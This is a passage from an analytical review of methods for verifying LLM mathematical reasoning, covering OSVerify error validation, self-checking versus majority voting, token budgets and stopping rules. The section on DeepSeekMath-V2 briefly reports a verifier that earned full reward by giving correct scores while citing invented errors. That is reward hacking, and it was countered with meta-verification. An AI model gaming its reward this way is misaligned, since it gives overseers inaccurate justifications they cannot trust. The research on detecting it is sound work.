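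They also added the validator to other error-finding methods. On Hard2Verify with a 5% limit, it raised the TNR of multi-agent debate from 78.8% to 84.6%, and that of Barkallah and colleagues' modular method, which rewrites the proof before checking it, from 89.6% to 94.4%. With no false rejections allowed, the modular method went from rejecting nothing to catching 92.6% of wrong solutions.

Barkallah and colleagues had already included a second stage with a narrower task. It may dismiss a reported error only by quoting a passage of the original proof that supplies what the rewritten version lacks, and it may not question the first checker's mathematics. This catches errors introduced by the rewriting but leaves mistaken objections in place. The OSVerify validator can reject such objections, which may explain part of its gain.

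OSVerify has also found errors in research papers that repeated ordinary reviews had missed. Liu, who helped develop it, describes an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve independent rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error. OSVerify did find one, although it ran on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The error affected three passages, and OSVerify proposed corrections for them. This is one case, chosen because it succeeded, but it is hard to attribute the result to a stronger model.

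### How the two methods scale with tokens

OSVerify makes many more calls than a single verdict requires, so its lead might come from the extra computation. On Hard2Verify, with 16 votes per alleged error, Nie and colleagues estimate that it uses about 187,000 tokens per solution: 52,000 to split the solution, 44,000 to propose errors and 92,000 to validate them.

They therefore compared the methods at equal numbers of input and output tokens. At about 128,000 tokens per Putnam solution and a 5% limit, voting caught 41.4% of wrong solutions, OSVerify 86.2%, and OSVerify with the trained validator 94.8%. On FirstProof-Eval, the trained validator reached a TNR of 58% with about a quarter of the tokens that the untrained one needed. (This leaves out the one-off cost of training.)

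The comparison somewhat favours OSVerify. For each budget, Nie and colleagues reported the best result on the test solutions, and they could choose both a depth and a number of votes for OSVerify but only a number of votes for the baseline. With 58 wrong solutions, that extra choice could add a few points by luck, but it is unlikely to explain a 45-point lead.

OSVerify also saturates, though voting on whole solutions had already done so at such budgets. Most of the benefit of greater depth came by the second level, and the long research proofs gained more from it than the Putnam solutions, many of which the model stopped splitting early. Extra validator votes helped most under strict limits on false rejections. On FirstProof-Eval with no false rejections allowed, going from 10 to 30 votes per error raised the TNR from 38.7% to 56.5% for gpt-oss-120b and from 13.6% to 52.3% for GPT-5-mini.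 Under a 10% limit, a few votes were generally enough. With a zero limit, the threshold depends on the worst-scoring correct solution, so one unlucky set of votes can raise it for all the other solutions.

### Checking the critic in DeepSeekMath-V2

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had earlier used a second stage to check criticisms, mainly for training. Their verifier writes an analysis of a proof and scores the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. At first they rewarded the verifier only for matching experts' scores, so it could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right low score while citing errors that didn't exist.

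To prevent this, they introduced meta-verification, in which a model judges whether the errors in an analysis are real and whether they justify the score. Experts rated a set of analyses, and Shao and colleagues used the ratings to train a meta-verifier. They then multiplied its quality score into the verifier's reward:

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

Under meta-verification, an analysis that gave the right score but invented errors received little reward. Meta-verification raised the average quality score of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without changing the accuracy of its proof scores. The same meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the quality scores, so part of the increase may come from analyses that fit the way that particular model scores.

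Shao and colleagues also used meta-verification to label new proofs without human help. The verifier writes n independent analyses of each proof. For each analysis that reports a problem, the meta-verifier gives m judgements, and the analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it. If at least k of the analyses that give the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no analysis that reports a problem is valid, the proof gets a score of 1. Otherwise, they discard the proof or send it to an expert.

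Suppose three of eight analyses give a proof 0 and the other five give it 1, with k = 2. A majority vote would accept the proof. This procedure gives it 0 if the meta-verifier upholds at least two of the three critical analyses, and leaves the matter open if it upholds only one. Like OSVerify, the procedure lets a critical minority override the majority if the criticism passes a check. The procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and the team's quality checks showed good agreement with experts. Shao and colleagues didn't compare it with voting at equal compute, so their results support the idea less directly than the OSVerify results do.

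They give much the same reason for it as Nie and colleagues, that reviewing reported problems is easier than finding them from scratch. *QED* (2026), by contrast, divides the work to save money. Its system for proving open problems first checks whether a proof addresses the right statement, cites real results and has a complete logical structure, and it checks the individual steps only if the proof passes.

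### What a later round should see

A second round can receive everything the first one wrote, or only its conclusion. The full reasoning may contain useful work, but it can also lead the model to repeat the same mistake. Liu favours a fresh start for the verifier. In Rethlas, a proof-writing system he describes, the generator keeps its notes between attempts, while each verifier call receives only the proof and its references.

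The result may also depend on whether the earlier work is presented as the model's own. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites research in which models failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors that appeared to come from another source. This supports presenting the earlier work as someone else's, as Guo and colleagues' prompt does, but Jin and colleagues' results on self-preference count against relying on that approach.

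Wu and Yao (2025), in *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, tested a method called Iter-VF, which gives the model only its latest answer and none of its earlier reasoning. In each round, the model checks that answer against the problem and then solves the problem again from the beginning. Because the model produces a new answer each time, the results are indirect evidence about verification.

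On the MATH-500 mathematics problems, Iter-VF beat both majority voting and selecting the best of several samples at limited budgets. It also beat a form of self-correction that carried all earlier reasoning forward, and whose performance collapsed as the history grew.

Wu and Yao also compared the methods on programming and on writing software commands, using two calls to Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by the second attempt, except in the first row, which is for a single attempt.

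| Method | HumanEval | MBPP | API-Bank level 1 | API-Bank level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 81.1 | 56.8 | 55.1 | 38.6 |
| Self-correction with earlier reasoning | 85.9 | 56.2 | 63.9 | 55.6 |
| Iter-VF with earlier answer only | 90.2 | 61.5 | 64.0 | 57.1 |

Leaving out the reasoning made a difference of four to five points on the programming tasks (HumanEval and MBPP) but almost none on level 1 of API-Bank. Wu and Yao point out that the reasoning on API-Bank is short, so the two methods have nearly the same prompt there. This fits the idea that old reasoning causes the harm. But the instructions also differ, since the model is told to refine its work in self-correction and to check an answer and start again in Iter-VF.

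The content of the earlier answer hardly mattered. On MATH-500, runs that began by checking the arbitrary answer "1" started ahead of runs that began with an ordinary attempt, but the ordinary runs soon caught up once they began checking too. The benefit therefore seems to come from the act of checking, which makes the model write out conditions it might otherwise overlook. In a classic puzzle, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. To check a guess of $1 for the ball, the model has to work out that the bat would cost $2 and the total would be $3. The method still turned some right answers into wrong ones, especially with small models, and Wu and Yao expect it to stop improving sooner than methods that keep more history.

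For verdicts, how much to pass on depends on the task of the later round.

| Method | Task of the later round | What it receives from the earlier one |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal Consistency | Judge the solution again | The verdict and its reasoning |
| Iter-VF | Check the answer and solve again | The latest answer |
| Meta-verification | Judge a critique | The whole critique and its score |
| OSVerify | Judge one alleged error | The allegation and its explanation |

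A verifier that must judge the solution again could do so without seeing the earlier argument. Given only the earlier verdict, "step 4", it could focus on that step but would need to find its own reason to object. A validator has to see the argument, because its task is to judge that argument.

### Adding outside knowledge

A later round can also bring in information that the earlier one lacked, which answers the sceptics' main objection. *From Questions to Queries to Insights* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a system that turns questions about road accidents into database queries. The database holds 4.4 million Wisconsin crash records, and many of its column names are cryptic abbreviations. After the system runs a query, a judge reads the question, the query and the first rows of the result. If the judge finds a fault, the system writes a new query, up to a total of three attempts.

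Without a judge, the system answered 80.7% of 300 questions correctly. The table shows how many wrong answers each version corrected and how many right answers it made wrong.

| Version | Repaired | Spoiled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without the data dictionary | 2 | 2 | 80.7% |
| Judge with the data dictionary | 8 | 1 | 83.0% |
| The same, with query results in the feedback | 10 | 1 | 83.7% |
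| Judge without the dictionary, plus fixed rules and a vote among five queries | 6 | 23 | 75.0% |

The data dictionary defines each column. In one case, the system answered a question about motorcycles with the column BIKEFLAG. According to the dictionary, that column records bicycles, and motorcycles have a separate column called CYCLFLAG. A judge without the dictionary could reread the query many times and still miss the error, because BIKEFLAG is a plausible name for a motorcycle column.

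These counts describe rewritten queries, so they are indirect evidence about verdicts. When Zhu and colleagues had the judges assess a fixed set of 297 queries, the dictionary helped much less. It reduced false acceptances from 33 to 31 of the 55 wrong queries, and wrongful rejections from 17 to 14 of the 242 correct ones. Much of the gain in the full system may therefore come from better advice on how to fix a query rather than better detection of faults.

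A third judge worked through a checklist that tied its assessment to evidence. It accepted 51 of the 55 wrong queries, so a more elaborate task isn't necessarily better. All the results come from one small model. Zhu and colleagues also designed the improved versions after studying failures on the same 300 questions, so the gains might shrink on new ones.

Findings from the physical sciences also suggest that knowledge matters more than rechecking. *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark in materials science, attributes failures of self-correction partly to how much domain knowledge checking requires, which is often nearly as much as solving the problem. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) tested a loop that gives the model a reference fact whenever a verifier flags an error. The model repaired 80–97% of the flagged errors. For one property, formation energy, the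 verifier caught only 19% of errors, and the error rate fell only from 31% to 24%. A more sensitive detector caught about 95% of errors where the system could extract the values, but the error rate didn't improve because the detector flagged errors without supplying a fact.

Outside evidence can also come from running tests on the work. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assigns separate roles to a model that checks other agents' command-line tasks. In one role, the model works out the requirements from the task description without seeing the agent's account of its work. In others, it proposes, runs and reviews tests in the finished environment. The comparison used 36 tasks, each with five attempts, some successful and some failed. This method ranked a successful attempt first on 30 of the tasks. The scoring method of Kwok and colleagues, which used the same model but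 only the recorded transcript, did so on 24.

The way the test treated ties may explain part of that lead. A method was credited with a task if any of the attempts it ranked first had succeeded, and Sun and colleagues rank mainly by five classes of verdict, which makes ties for first place more likely than fine-grained scores do. The experiment changed both the division of labour and the available evidence, so it can't show how much each contributed.

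### Does this support repeated self-critique?

Sceptics can accept all these results and still reject plain repeated self-critique. OSVerify is sequential only in that validation follows proposal. The calls within each stage are independent and could run in parallel, and about half of its tokens on Hard2Verify are used for voting on alleged errors. No verifier rechecks its own verdict, and no step is repeated until its result is stable. The labelling procedure in *DeepSeekMath-V2* similarly runs many independent analyses, then many independent judgements of them.

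The results don't support plain parallel sampling either, since voting on whole solutions did far worse at the same token budget. They favour searching widely first, then testing each finding separately.

Temporal Consistency sometimes gives the next round a narrower task. When a verifier has reported an error in step 4, for example, it starts the next round with a specific allegation and an argument for it, much like an OSVerify validator. When it has accepted the solution, it has no allegation to test and must search the whole solution again. If the narrower task explains the benefit, self-checking should be better at withdrawing false alarms than at catching errors it missed the first time. Counting the verdict changes in each direction would test this. A fuller test would start from the same first-round reports and compare two second rounds that use the same number of tokens, one that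 judges the whole solution again and one that judges only the reported errors.

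## Do the gains come from the rounds, the extra calls or the prompt?

Self-checking in Guo and colleagues' experiments differs from majority voting in three ways. It makes more calls, gives each verifier its own previous verdict, and switches to a different prompt after the first round. Any of these could raise the score. Only a gain from seeing the previous verdict would show that self-critique works, because a user can make more calls or write a better prompt without self-critique.

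### Counting the calls

Guo and colleagues gave every method five verifiers, but the number of calls differed. On ProcessBench with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, voting used 5 calls per solution and debate used 10. Self-checking ran for 3.32 rounds on average, or 5 × 3.32 = 16.6 calls. It beat voting by 6.5 points but used 3.3 times as many calls.

The average number of rounds also limits where that lead can come from. With q = 3, the procedure can't stop before round 3, and it stops there only if the majority verdict has been the same since round 1. Every solution that takes longer adds at least one round, so at most 32% of the solutions went past round 3. For the rest, the procedure returned the same verdict as a vote after round 1 but used three times as many calls. On MathCheck*, the average was 3.13 rounds, so self-checking could change the round 1 verdict on at most 13% of the solutions, and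 it led voting by only 0.2 points.

The number of calls is a crude measure of cost, because later calls have longer prompts. Suppose a problem and its solution take up 1,000 tokens, and a verifier generates 2,000 tokens of reasoning with each verdict. A fresh vote then uses 1,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. A later round of self-checking uses 3,000 input tokens, because the prompt also contains the verifier's previous reasoning. In the second round of debate, a verifier that receives the reasoning of four others uses 9,000 input tokens. The table expresses each method's total cost as an equivalent number of fresh votes.

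| Method | Calls | Input tokens at one-eighth of the output price | All tokens counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Debate | 10 | 12.4 | 23.3 |
| Self-checking | 16.6 | 18.0 | 24.3 |

*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* uses the one-eighth ratio for GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B-A3B, based on their prices. Counting all tokens equally better reflects the amount of computation, since a model does roughly the same arithmetic to read a token as to write one. A matched budget for voting would therefore be 17, 18 or 24 votes, depending on the measure. Debate uses far fewer calls than self-checking but almost as much computation.

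Caching favours voting over self-checking, especially if the verifier writes a lot. When several calls begin with the same text, a provider can process that text once and reuse the result. All the votes on a solution have the same prompt, so processing it for 17 votes may take little more computation than for one. In self-checking, each verifier has its own earlier reasoning, which the system has to process anew in every round.

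Voting is also faster when all the votes can run at once, but this advantage can disappear on a busy system. *Pessimistic Verification* ran all its methods with the same number of simultaneous calls. One pass of GPT-5-mini took 6.15 seconds per solution, and twelve parallel passes took 78.55 seconds, almost thirteen times as long.

Guo and colleagues charted their scores against cost in dollars. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the settings they tried for q and the maximum number of rounds cost between about $0.0012 and $0.0020 per problem, and the more expensive settings generally scored a few points higher. But all their voting results use five votes, so the chart can't show how well voting would have scored for the same money.

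### What the ablation supports

An ablation removes parts of a method to find out what each part contributes. Guo and colleagues ran one on ProcessBench with R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The table also includes the scores for voting and debate from their main experiment.

| Version | Calls per solution | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 1 | 29.3 |
| Five votes | 5 | 48.9 |
| One verifier, repeated self-checks | at least 3 | 53.5 |
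| Five verifiers, one self-check | 10 | 55.1 |
| Debate | 10 | 57.6 |
| Full method | at least 15 | 67.2 |

(The minimum of three calls for the single verifier assumes that q was still 3.)

A rise of almost 20 points from a single pass to five votes is surprisingly large for a method that gains little elsewhere. The single pass used greedy decoding, while the votes were random samples. Greedy decoding can make reasoning models repeat themselves, so part of the rise may come from the change in decoding. The average score of one sampled verdict would show whether it does, but Guo and colleagues don't report it.

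The choice of baseline matters. The paper credits repeated checking and the use of several verifiers with gains of about 25 points each over a single pass. Compared with five votes, one verifier that keeps checking itself gains only 4.6 points, and five verifiers with one self-check gain 6.2.

The 4.6-point difference is still interesting because the single verifier may have used fewer calls than the vote. It needs only three if its verdict doesn't change. This is the only comparison in the paper where self-checking may have beaten voting without using more calls, but we can't be sure without the average number of rounds for this version.

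Both methods used ten calls, and debate scored 2.5 points higher than five verifiers that each checked their own reasoning once. So reading others' reasoning helped verifiers at least as much here as rereading their own, which counts against the argument for keeping them apart. But debate had a larger token budget, and 2.5 points is a small lead for a single run.

The best evidence for repeated rounds is the rise from 55.1 with one self-check to 67.2 with the full method. Both versions use the self-check prompt after round 1, so adding that prompt can't explain the 12.1-point gain. But the full method needs at least five more calls per solution, and Guo and colleagues didn't test how much five more independent verdicts with the same prompt would have added.

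It is also odd that the later rounds added twice as much as the first self-check, because in the two-state model of verdicts each round adds less than the one before. Balanced F1 needn't follow that model exactly, and the procedure runs its extra rounds on solutions whose verdicts are still changing, where there may be more to gain. Chance could also have contributed, since each version ran only once.

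### The prompt changes after the first round

The self-check prompt is stricter than the first-round prompt. It instructs the verifier to re-solve each paragraph, report even minor errors and distrust the earlier verdict. A verifier could follow most of these instructions without seeing an earlier verdict.

Debate is a rough comparison, because its second-round prompt is worded more mildly. The verifier receives the other verifiers' reasoning as "additional information" and must analyse the solution and return the earliest error. The prompt doesn't mention minor errors or warn that the earlier verdicts may be wrong.

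For Llama 3.1 8B, a second round of self-checking raised the score to 35.5 on ProcessBench and 60.2 on MathCheck*, while a second round of debate left it at 5.6 and 6.8, about the same as voting. A balanced F1 of about 5 means that the model judged at most about 5% of one group of solutions correctly, either the correct ones or the wrong ones. The instruction to report minor errors could have helped if the model was accepting nearly everything, and the warning about the first verifier's mistakes could have helped if it was finding errors nearly everywhere.

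With scores this low, the five verifiers must mostly have been making the same kind of mistake, so the reasoning a verifier read in debate was probably much like the reasoning it reread in self-checking. The wording of the prompt is therefore a likely cause of the difference. But debate also gives the verifier several critiques at once, which could make a shared mistake look more convincing.

For most of the other models, the prompt can't have mattered this much, because the total gain from self-checking was far smaller. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Guo and colleagues also raised the temperature from 0.7 in the first round to 1 in later rounds. A higher temperature makes the output more random, so the later verdicts would have differed somewhat from the votes even with the same prompt.

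Two missing controls would separate these effects. One is a larger vote with the strict prompt, which would have to drop its references to a first verifier but could keep its instructions to re-solve each paragraph and report any error. About 17 votes would match self-checking in number of calls, and 24 would match it in computation under the assumptions above. If the larger vote scored as well as self-checking, users could skip the rounds and get their verdicts sooner.

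The other comparison would use fresh re-checks, in which the verifiers apply the strict prompt and the same stopping rule over the same number of rounds without seeing their earlier verdicts. Any remaining advantage of the full method would come from seeing the earlier verdict and its reasoning. If there were no advantage, the method would amount to repeated sampling with a good prompt and a stopping rule.

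Extra votes with the original prompt probably wouldn't have closed the gap. The tuned voting rule in Nie and colleagues' tests did no better with 64 votes than with 16, and the Tsinghua team found that majority voting hardly improved with more samples. The number of calls is therefore the least likely of the three explanations. Choosing between the prompt and the rounds is harder, and the answer may differ between models. The results for Llama 3.1 8B point to the prompt, while the ablation on R1-Distill-Llama-8B suggests that repetition also helped.

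### Longer thinking against more votes

Pandit and colleagues compared two other ways to use more compute for verification on Hard2Verify, where their verifiers labelled every step of a solution as correct or incorrect. One was to raise the reasoning effort from low to high, which increased balanced F1 from 59.69 to 70.93 for gpt-oss-20b and from 61.46 to 74.64 for gpt-oss-120b. GPT-5's score rose by 12.3% of its starting value.

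They then tried to match the high-effort score of gpt-oss-20b with votes at low effort. They collected 32 low-effort responses for each solution, drew between 4 and 16 of them at random, and took a majority vote on each step. They repeated the draw ten times for each number of votes. The score barely moved, and even 16 votes came nowhere near 70.93. (They drew with replacement, so a set of 16 contained only about 13 different responses on average, but this hardly matters when the curve is flat.)

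This experiment tests longer thinking within one pass, not repeated rounds. The researchers also don't report token counts for the effort levels, so the budgets may not have matched.

Pandit and colleagues suggest that voting doesn't help because a verifier has to work through the steps in order, so more time to think is worth more than several "rushed" judgements. This is plausible, but low-effort samples also go through the steps in order. Voting could just as well fail to help because the majority rule discards an error that only a few samples find.

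The Tsinghua team's results support the second explanation. With GPT-5-mini, both simple and progressive pessimistic verification gave a higher balanced F1 per token than a longer chain of thought, even counting the tokens used to reread the solution. This held on 300 solutions from IMO-GradingBench, on Hard2Verify and on QiuZhen-Bench, the team's own set of university-level problems.

The comparison covers only one model, because the team couldn't adjust the reasoning effort of the Qwen models. The labels in QiuZhen-Bench come from GPT-5, so the scores there measure agreement with another OpenAI model. But the ranking was the same on the two benchmarks with human labels, one of which Pandit and colleagues used.

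The two papers agree that majority voting adds almost nothing. They reach opposite conclusions about parallel sampling because only the Tsinghua team also tried pessimistic aggregation. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a low-effort pass catches an error 30% of the time and a high-effort pass catches it 60% of the time at five times the cost. Both raise false alarms on 2% of correct solutions. If the passes are independent, the same budget then buys one of the following:

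| Use of the budget | TNR | TPR | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One high-effort pass | 60% | 98% | 0.74 |
| Majority of five low-effort passes | 16% | almost 100% | 0.28 |
| Five low-effort passes, pessimistic | 83% | 90% | 0.87 |

Parallel sampling wins when the five verdicts are combined under the pessimistic rule. An experimenter who tried only the majority rule on the same verdicts would conclude instead that parallel sampling is useless and that the verifier needs to think longer. Real passes share many of their mistakes, so the advantage would be smaller in practice. A longer chain of thought might also catch errors that every low-effort pass misses.

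The pessimistic rule might also do worse in Pandit and colleagues' task than on whole solutions. Their solutions have about nine steps on average, and a verifier can raise a false alarm at each one. If a single response were enough to mark a step wrong, the rule could reject many correct steps. Pandit and colleagues would need to test this, which they could do without new calls by using the 32 responses they already have.

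Guo and colleagues could do the same with their first-round verdicts. If any of the five verifiers reported an error, a program could return the step named most often among those reports. This rule would also need no extra model calls, and it would be a stronger baseline for self-checking than majority voting. It might still do badly with their smallest models. Almost all the false alarms that the Tsinghua team reviewed for Qwen3-30B-A3B were baseless, and a 7B model could well raise more such alarms.

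### Matched budgets in problem solving

No published experiment seems to compare repeated self-checking of verdicts with parallel votes at a matched budget. Several studies have made this comparison for problem solving, where the model revises its answer. These studies are indirect evidence about verdicts, but they show how much the result can depend on what counts as an equal budget.

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, report the strongest results in favour of revision. They tested five open models on two years of the AIME mathematics competition and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In the parallel version, a model wrote three, six or nine independent solutions and their program took a vote. In the sequential version, the model wrote one solution and continued it in two, five or eight more steps, with prompts such as "Wait, continue your analysis"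 that instructed it to look for gaps and errors. The program then combined the answers from all the steps.

The sequential version scored higher in 43 of 45 comparisons, with one tie and one loss. The table shows accuracy in per cent for three of the models with six solutions or steps.

| Model | AIME 2025, sequential | AIME 2025, parallel | GPQA-Diamond, sequential | GPQA-Diamond, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
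| Qwen3-235B | 76.7 | 30.0 | 80.3 | 68.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 63.3 | 43.3 | 74.8 | 73.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.0 | 53.3 | 72.7 | 71.2 |

The budgets match only in the maximum number of tokens the model could write. Each call had a limit of 4,096 tokens, so six calls could produce up to 24,576 in either version. A parallel call that reaches the limit before giving an answer adds nothing to the vote, while the sequential version can continue the work in the next call. AIME problems often need long solutions, and the sequential version led there by an average of about 19 points. Its median lead on GPQA-Diamond was 2.5 points.

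Qwen3-235B's parallel scores also suggest that the limit was too low. On AIME 2024, it scored 40.0% with both six and nine solutions, while the much smaller Qwen3-30B scored 50.0% with six and 46.7% with nine. A larger model from the same family would normally do better, unless it writes longer solutions and more of them get cut off.

The limit also leaves out the tokens the model reads from earlier steps. If each of six sequential steps uses the full 4,096 tokens and receives everything written before it, the model reads 61,440 tokens of its own text, two and a half times as many as it writes. A limit based on computation would therefore have allowed many more parallel solutions.

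Sharma and Chopra's scores are also inconsistent. Their main results give gpt-oss-20b 60.0% on AIME 2025 with six steps, but their detailed results for the same setting list seven ways to combine the steps, and none exceeds 50.0%. The parallel version scored 46.7%, so the six-step version's lead could be 13 points or 3, and 3 points is one problem on a 30-problem test.

Sharma and Chopra also tested Qwen3-30B on GPQA-Diamond and forced both versions to use their full budgets, which ranged from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. The sequential version still led by 6.6 to 8.9 points, so its lead didn't depend on the parallel version leaving tokens unused. However, each parallel solution still had to fit within its share of the total budget.

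Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Think Deep, Think Fast*. They plotted accuracy against the amount of computation used on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond. For two reasoning models, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, majority voting beat almost every other method, including sequential revision. Among models not trained for reasoning, revision beat voting on all the tasks with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, but voting beat most other methods with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

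Wang and colleagues' prompt may have put revision at a disadvantage. Before each revision, they asked the model to criticise its previous answer, in a request that began "Since we have a weak Answer" even when the answer was right. This wording may lead a model to abandon a correct solution. They also ran the revision methods only once because of the cost, and they warn that the results may be volatile. Still, voting did well with both reasoning models, which are closer to today's verifiers than the other two models.

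*Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) accounts for computation more fully. It gives every method the same number of arithmetic operations per question and counts everything the model processed, including prompts it reread. The paper's method, ARR, starts with four solutions and revises each until a revision leaves it unchanged. It then starts a new solution in that one's place, and ends with a vote.

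At the largest budget, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, ARR and plain majority voting were equally accurate within the margin of error on three of five mathematical benchmarks. Voting was better on the other two, by up to 7.3 points. ARR used so much of its budget on revision that it produced only about a sixth as many votes. Most of ARR's gains came from new solutions, which added between 3.0 and 6.0 points, while revising the initial four added at most 2.5.

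Simple sequential revision, which kept sampling new continuations of the same solutions until the budget ran out, did much worse. Its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 79.3% to 59.0% as the budget grew. A similar procedure did very well in Sharma and Chopra's tests, but here it made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct. Bilal and colleagues also tested a version based on SETS, an earlier method in which the model checks and corrects each solution until it judges the solution correct. The added critique made the result 1.5 points worse than ARR on MATH500, and elsewhere the difference was within the margin of error.

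Revision looks better if waiting time matters more than computation. On some of the MATH500 problems, using one graphics processor, ARR took a median of 78.5 seconds per question, and voting took 176.5 seconds for the same accuracy. ARR saves time because the model can confirm unchanged text in blocks instead of rewriting it one token at a time. Voting was slow because it generated many solutions, only four at a time. When Bilal and colleagues limited waiting time instead, the two methods were equally accurate, and voting used less than half as much computation as ARR.

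Whether revision was worth the computation depended mainly on its net repair, which is the number of wrong answers it corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of revisions. Across combinations of model and benchmark, the correlation between net repair and ARR's lead over voting was 0.76. ARR led by 1.3 points on average where net repair was above 0.25%, and voting led by 8.7 points where it was negative. A revision can therefore improve answers slightly and still be a worse use of computation than another vote.

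The two largest leads for ARR, of 7.0 and 14.5 points, came mostly from formatting rather than reasoning. Only 37–41% of the first solutions by Google's Gemma 4 put the final answer in the required box, compared with 98–100% after revision. Formatting may also have affected Guo and colleagues' experiments, where the verifier had to put its verdict in a box. Each further round gives the verifier another chance to return a verdict that the program can read. This might explain part of the rise for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which scored poorly on grade-school problems in a single pass. Measuring the share of unreadable verdicts in each round would test this explanation.

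In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) tested a current model, GPT-5.5, with skills, which are written instructions for a kind of task. Using an initial skill, they gave the model the same number of calls either for independent attempts or for a sequence in which it saw the task and its previous response. They also tested a single call with an improved skill, which a separate process had developed over several rounds of feedback. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in question answering (SearchQA) and spreadsheet work (SpreadsheetBench).

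| Method | SearchQA | SpreadsheetBench |
|---|---|---|
| Initial skill, one attempt | 75.64 | 50.53 |
| Independent attempts, any correct | 77.50 | 54.80 |
| Sequential revision, last attempt | 75.79 | 45.20 |
| Improved skill, one attempt | 77.93 | 85.77 |

In the parallel scores, a task counts as solved if any attempt is right. A real system would have to pick out the right attempt, so these scores are an upper limit for parallel sampling and can't show that voting beats revision. On LiveMath, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, the parallel score rose from 49.06 to 68.87, but repeated guessing alone would raise such a score.

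The revision scores, which don't depend on this assumption, are hardly better than a single attempt on SearchQA and worse on SpreadsheetBench. Even perfect selection added only 4.3 points on SpreadsheetBench, so the independent attempts must have failed on mostly the same tasks. The improved skill added 35 points with one call. Its instructions were to inspect the workbook, write actual values instead of formulas that left cells empty, and check the saved file. Developing those instructions took many calls and feedback on which attempts had failed, but they can be reused on every later task. For a verifier, this would mean improving the checking prompt on labelled solutions before adding rounds or votes.

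## Is a verdict that stops changing more likely to be right?

Guo and colleagues conclude from their experiments that a verdict's stability over time can reliably indicate that it is correct. If so, a program can use the verdicts alone to determine when it has checked a solution enough. But a verifier may also repeat a verdict because it can't find its own mistake, or because it has just reread its own argument.

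### What the two conditions catch

The procedure stops once the majority verdict has stayed the same for q rounds and its support has not shrunk. It therefore keeps running while the leading verdict is still switching, say between step 2 and step 4, or while verifiers are abandoning it. Suppose only 20% of the verifiers judge a solution correctly in round 1, the rest all give the same wrong verdict, and each later round corrects 30% of the wrong verdicts and spoils 10% of the right ones. Support for the wrong verdict then falls from 80% to 58% in round 2 and 45% in round 3. With q = 2 and no condition on support, the procedure would stop after round 2 and return the wrong verdict.

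The condition on support also delays some correct verdicts. If all five verifiers are right in round 1, all five must repeat their verdict twice before the procedure can stop after round 3. If each re-check has a 10% chance of making a right verdict wrong, this happens only 35% of the time (0.9^10). The rule is less strict when the verifiers start with a bare majority of three, which only has to avoid losing support.

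### The measured effect on accuracy and cost

Guo and colleagues tried four values of q on ProcessBench with R1-Distill-Llama-8B. With q = 0 the procedure is a plain vote. With q = 1 there is nothing to compare, so it stops after one self-check.

| q | Rounds | Calls per solution | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 48.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 55.1 |
| 2 | at least 2 | at least 10 | 66.2 |
| 3 | at least 3 | at least 15 | 67.2 |

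They take the rise as a sign that stricter stability requirements lead to more accurate verdicts. But a higher q also leads to more rounds, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributes to the rise.

The step from q = 1 to q = 2 is the most informative. If the majority holds from round 1 to round 2 and keeps its support, both settings stop there and return the same verdict. The 11.1-point gain must come from solutions on which the majority was changing or losing support. (This assumes that both runs had the same first two rounds, which is likely because Guo and colleagues fixed the random seed for open models.) So instability seems to identify solutions that benefit from more checking. That helps in deciding where to use more calls, but it doesn't show that the stable verdicts were right. Raising q to 3 added only one point and required at least five more calls on every solution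 that would have stopped after two rounds at q = 2.

Guo and colleagues also compared q = 3 with a version that always ran ten rounds, using R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Benchmark | F1 with stopping rule | Average rounds | F1 after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathCheck* | 89.5 | 3.13 | 88.4 |
| ProcessBench | 71.3 | 3.32 | 71.3 |
| PRM800K | 57.7 | 3.55 | 53.7 |

The stopping rule clearly saves calls, using between 16 and 18 per solution instead of the 50 needed for ten rounds. Its effect on accuracy is much less certain. On ProcessBench, by far the largest of the three benchmarks, running all ten rounds took 33 more calls per solution and did not change the score. Either the verdicts hardly changed after round 3, or the corrections and new mistakes cancelled out.

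The largest gap, four points on PRM800K, was measured on 300 problems. That is about 12 verdicts if the sample is evenly balanced and both rates fell by the same amount. If the two versions differed in correctness on 40 problems, chance alone would produce a gap of 12 or more about 8% of the time. One run on one model is weak evidence that continuing to check after a verdict stops changing makes it worse.

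The averages also show that many solutions stopped at round 3, the earliest the rule allowed. At most 55% went past round 3 on PRM800K, compared with the limits of 32% on ProcessBench and 13% on MathCheck* already calculated. The true shares are probably lower, because a solution that doesn't stop at round 3 often needs several more rounds. For example, if the majority changes in round 3, the earliest possible stop is round 5. For most solutions, the comparison is therefore between three rounds and ten. A program that always ran three rounds would have returned the same verdicts on them, but Guo and colleagues didn't test one.

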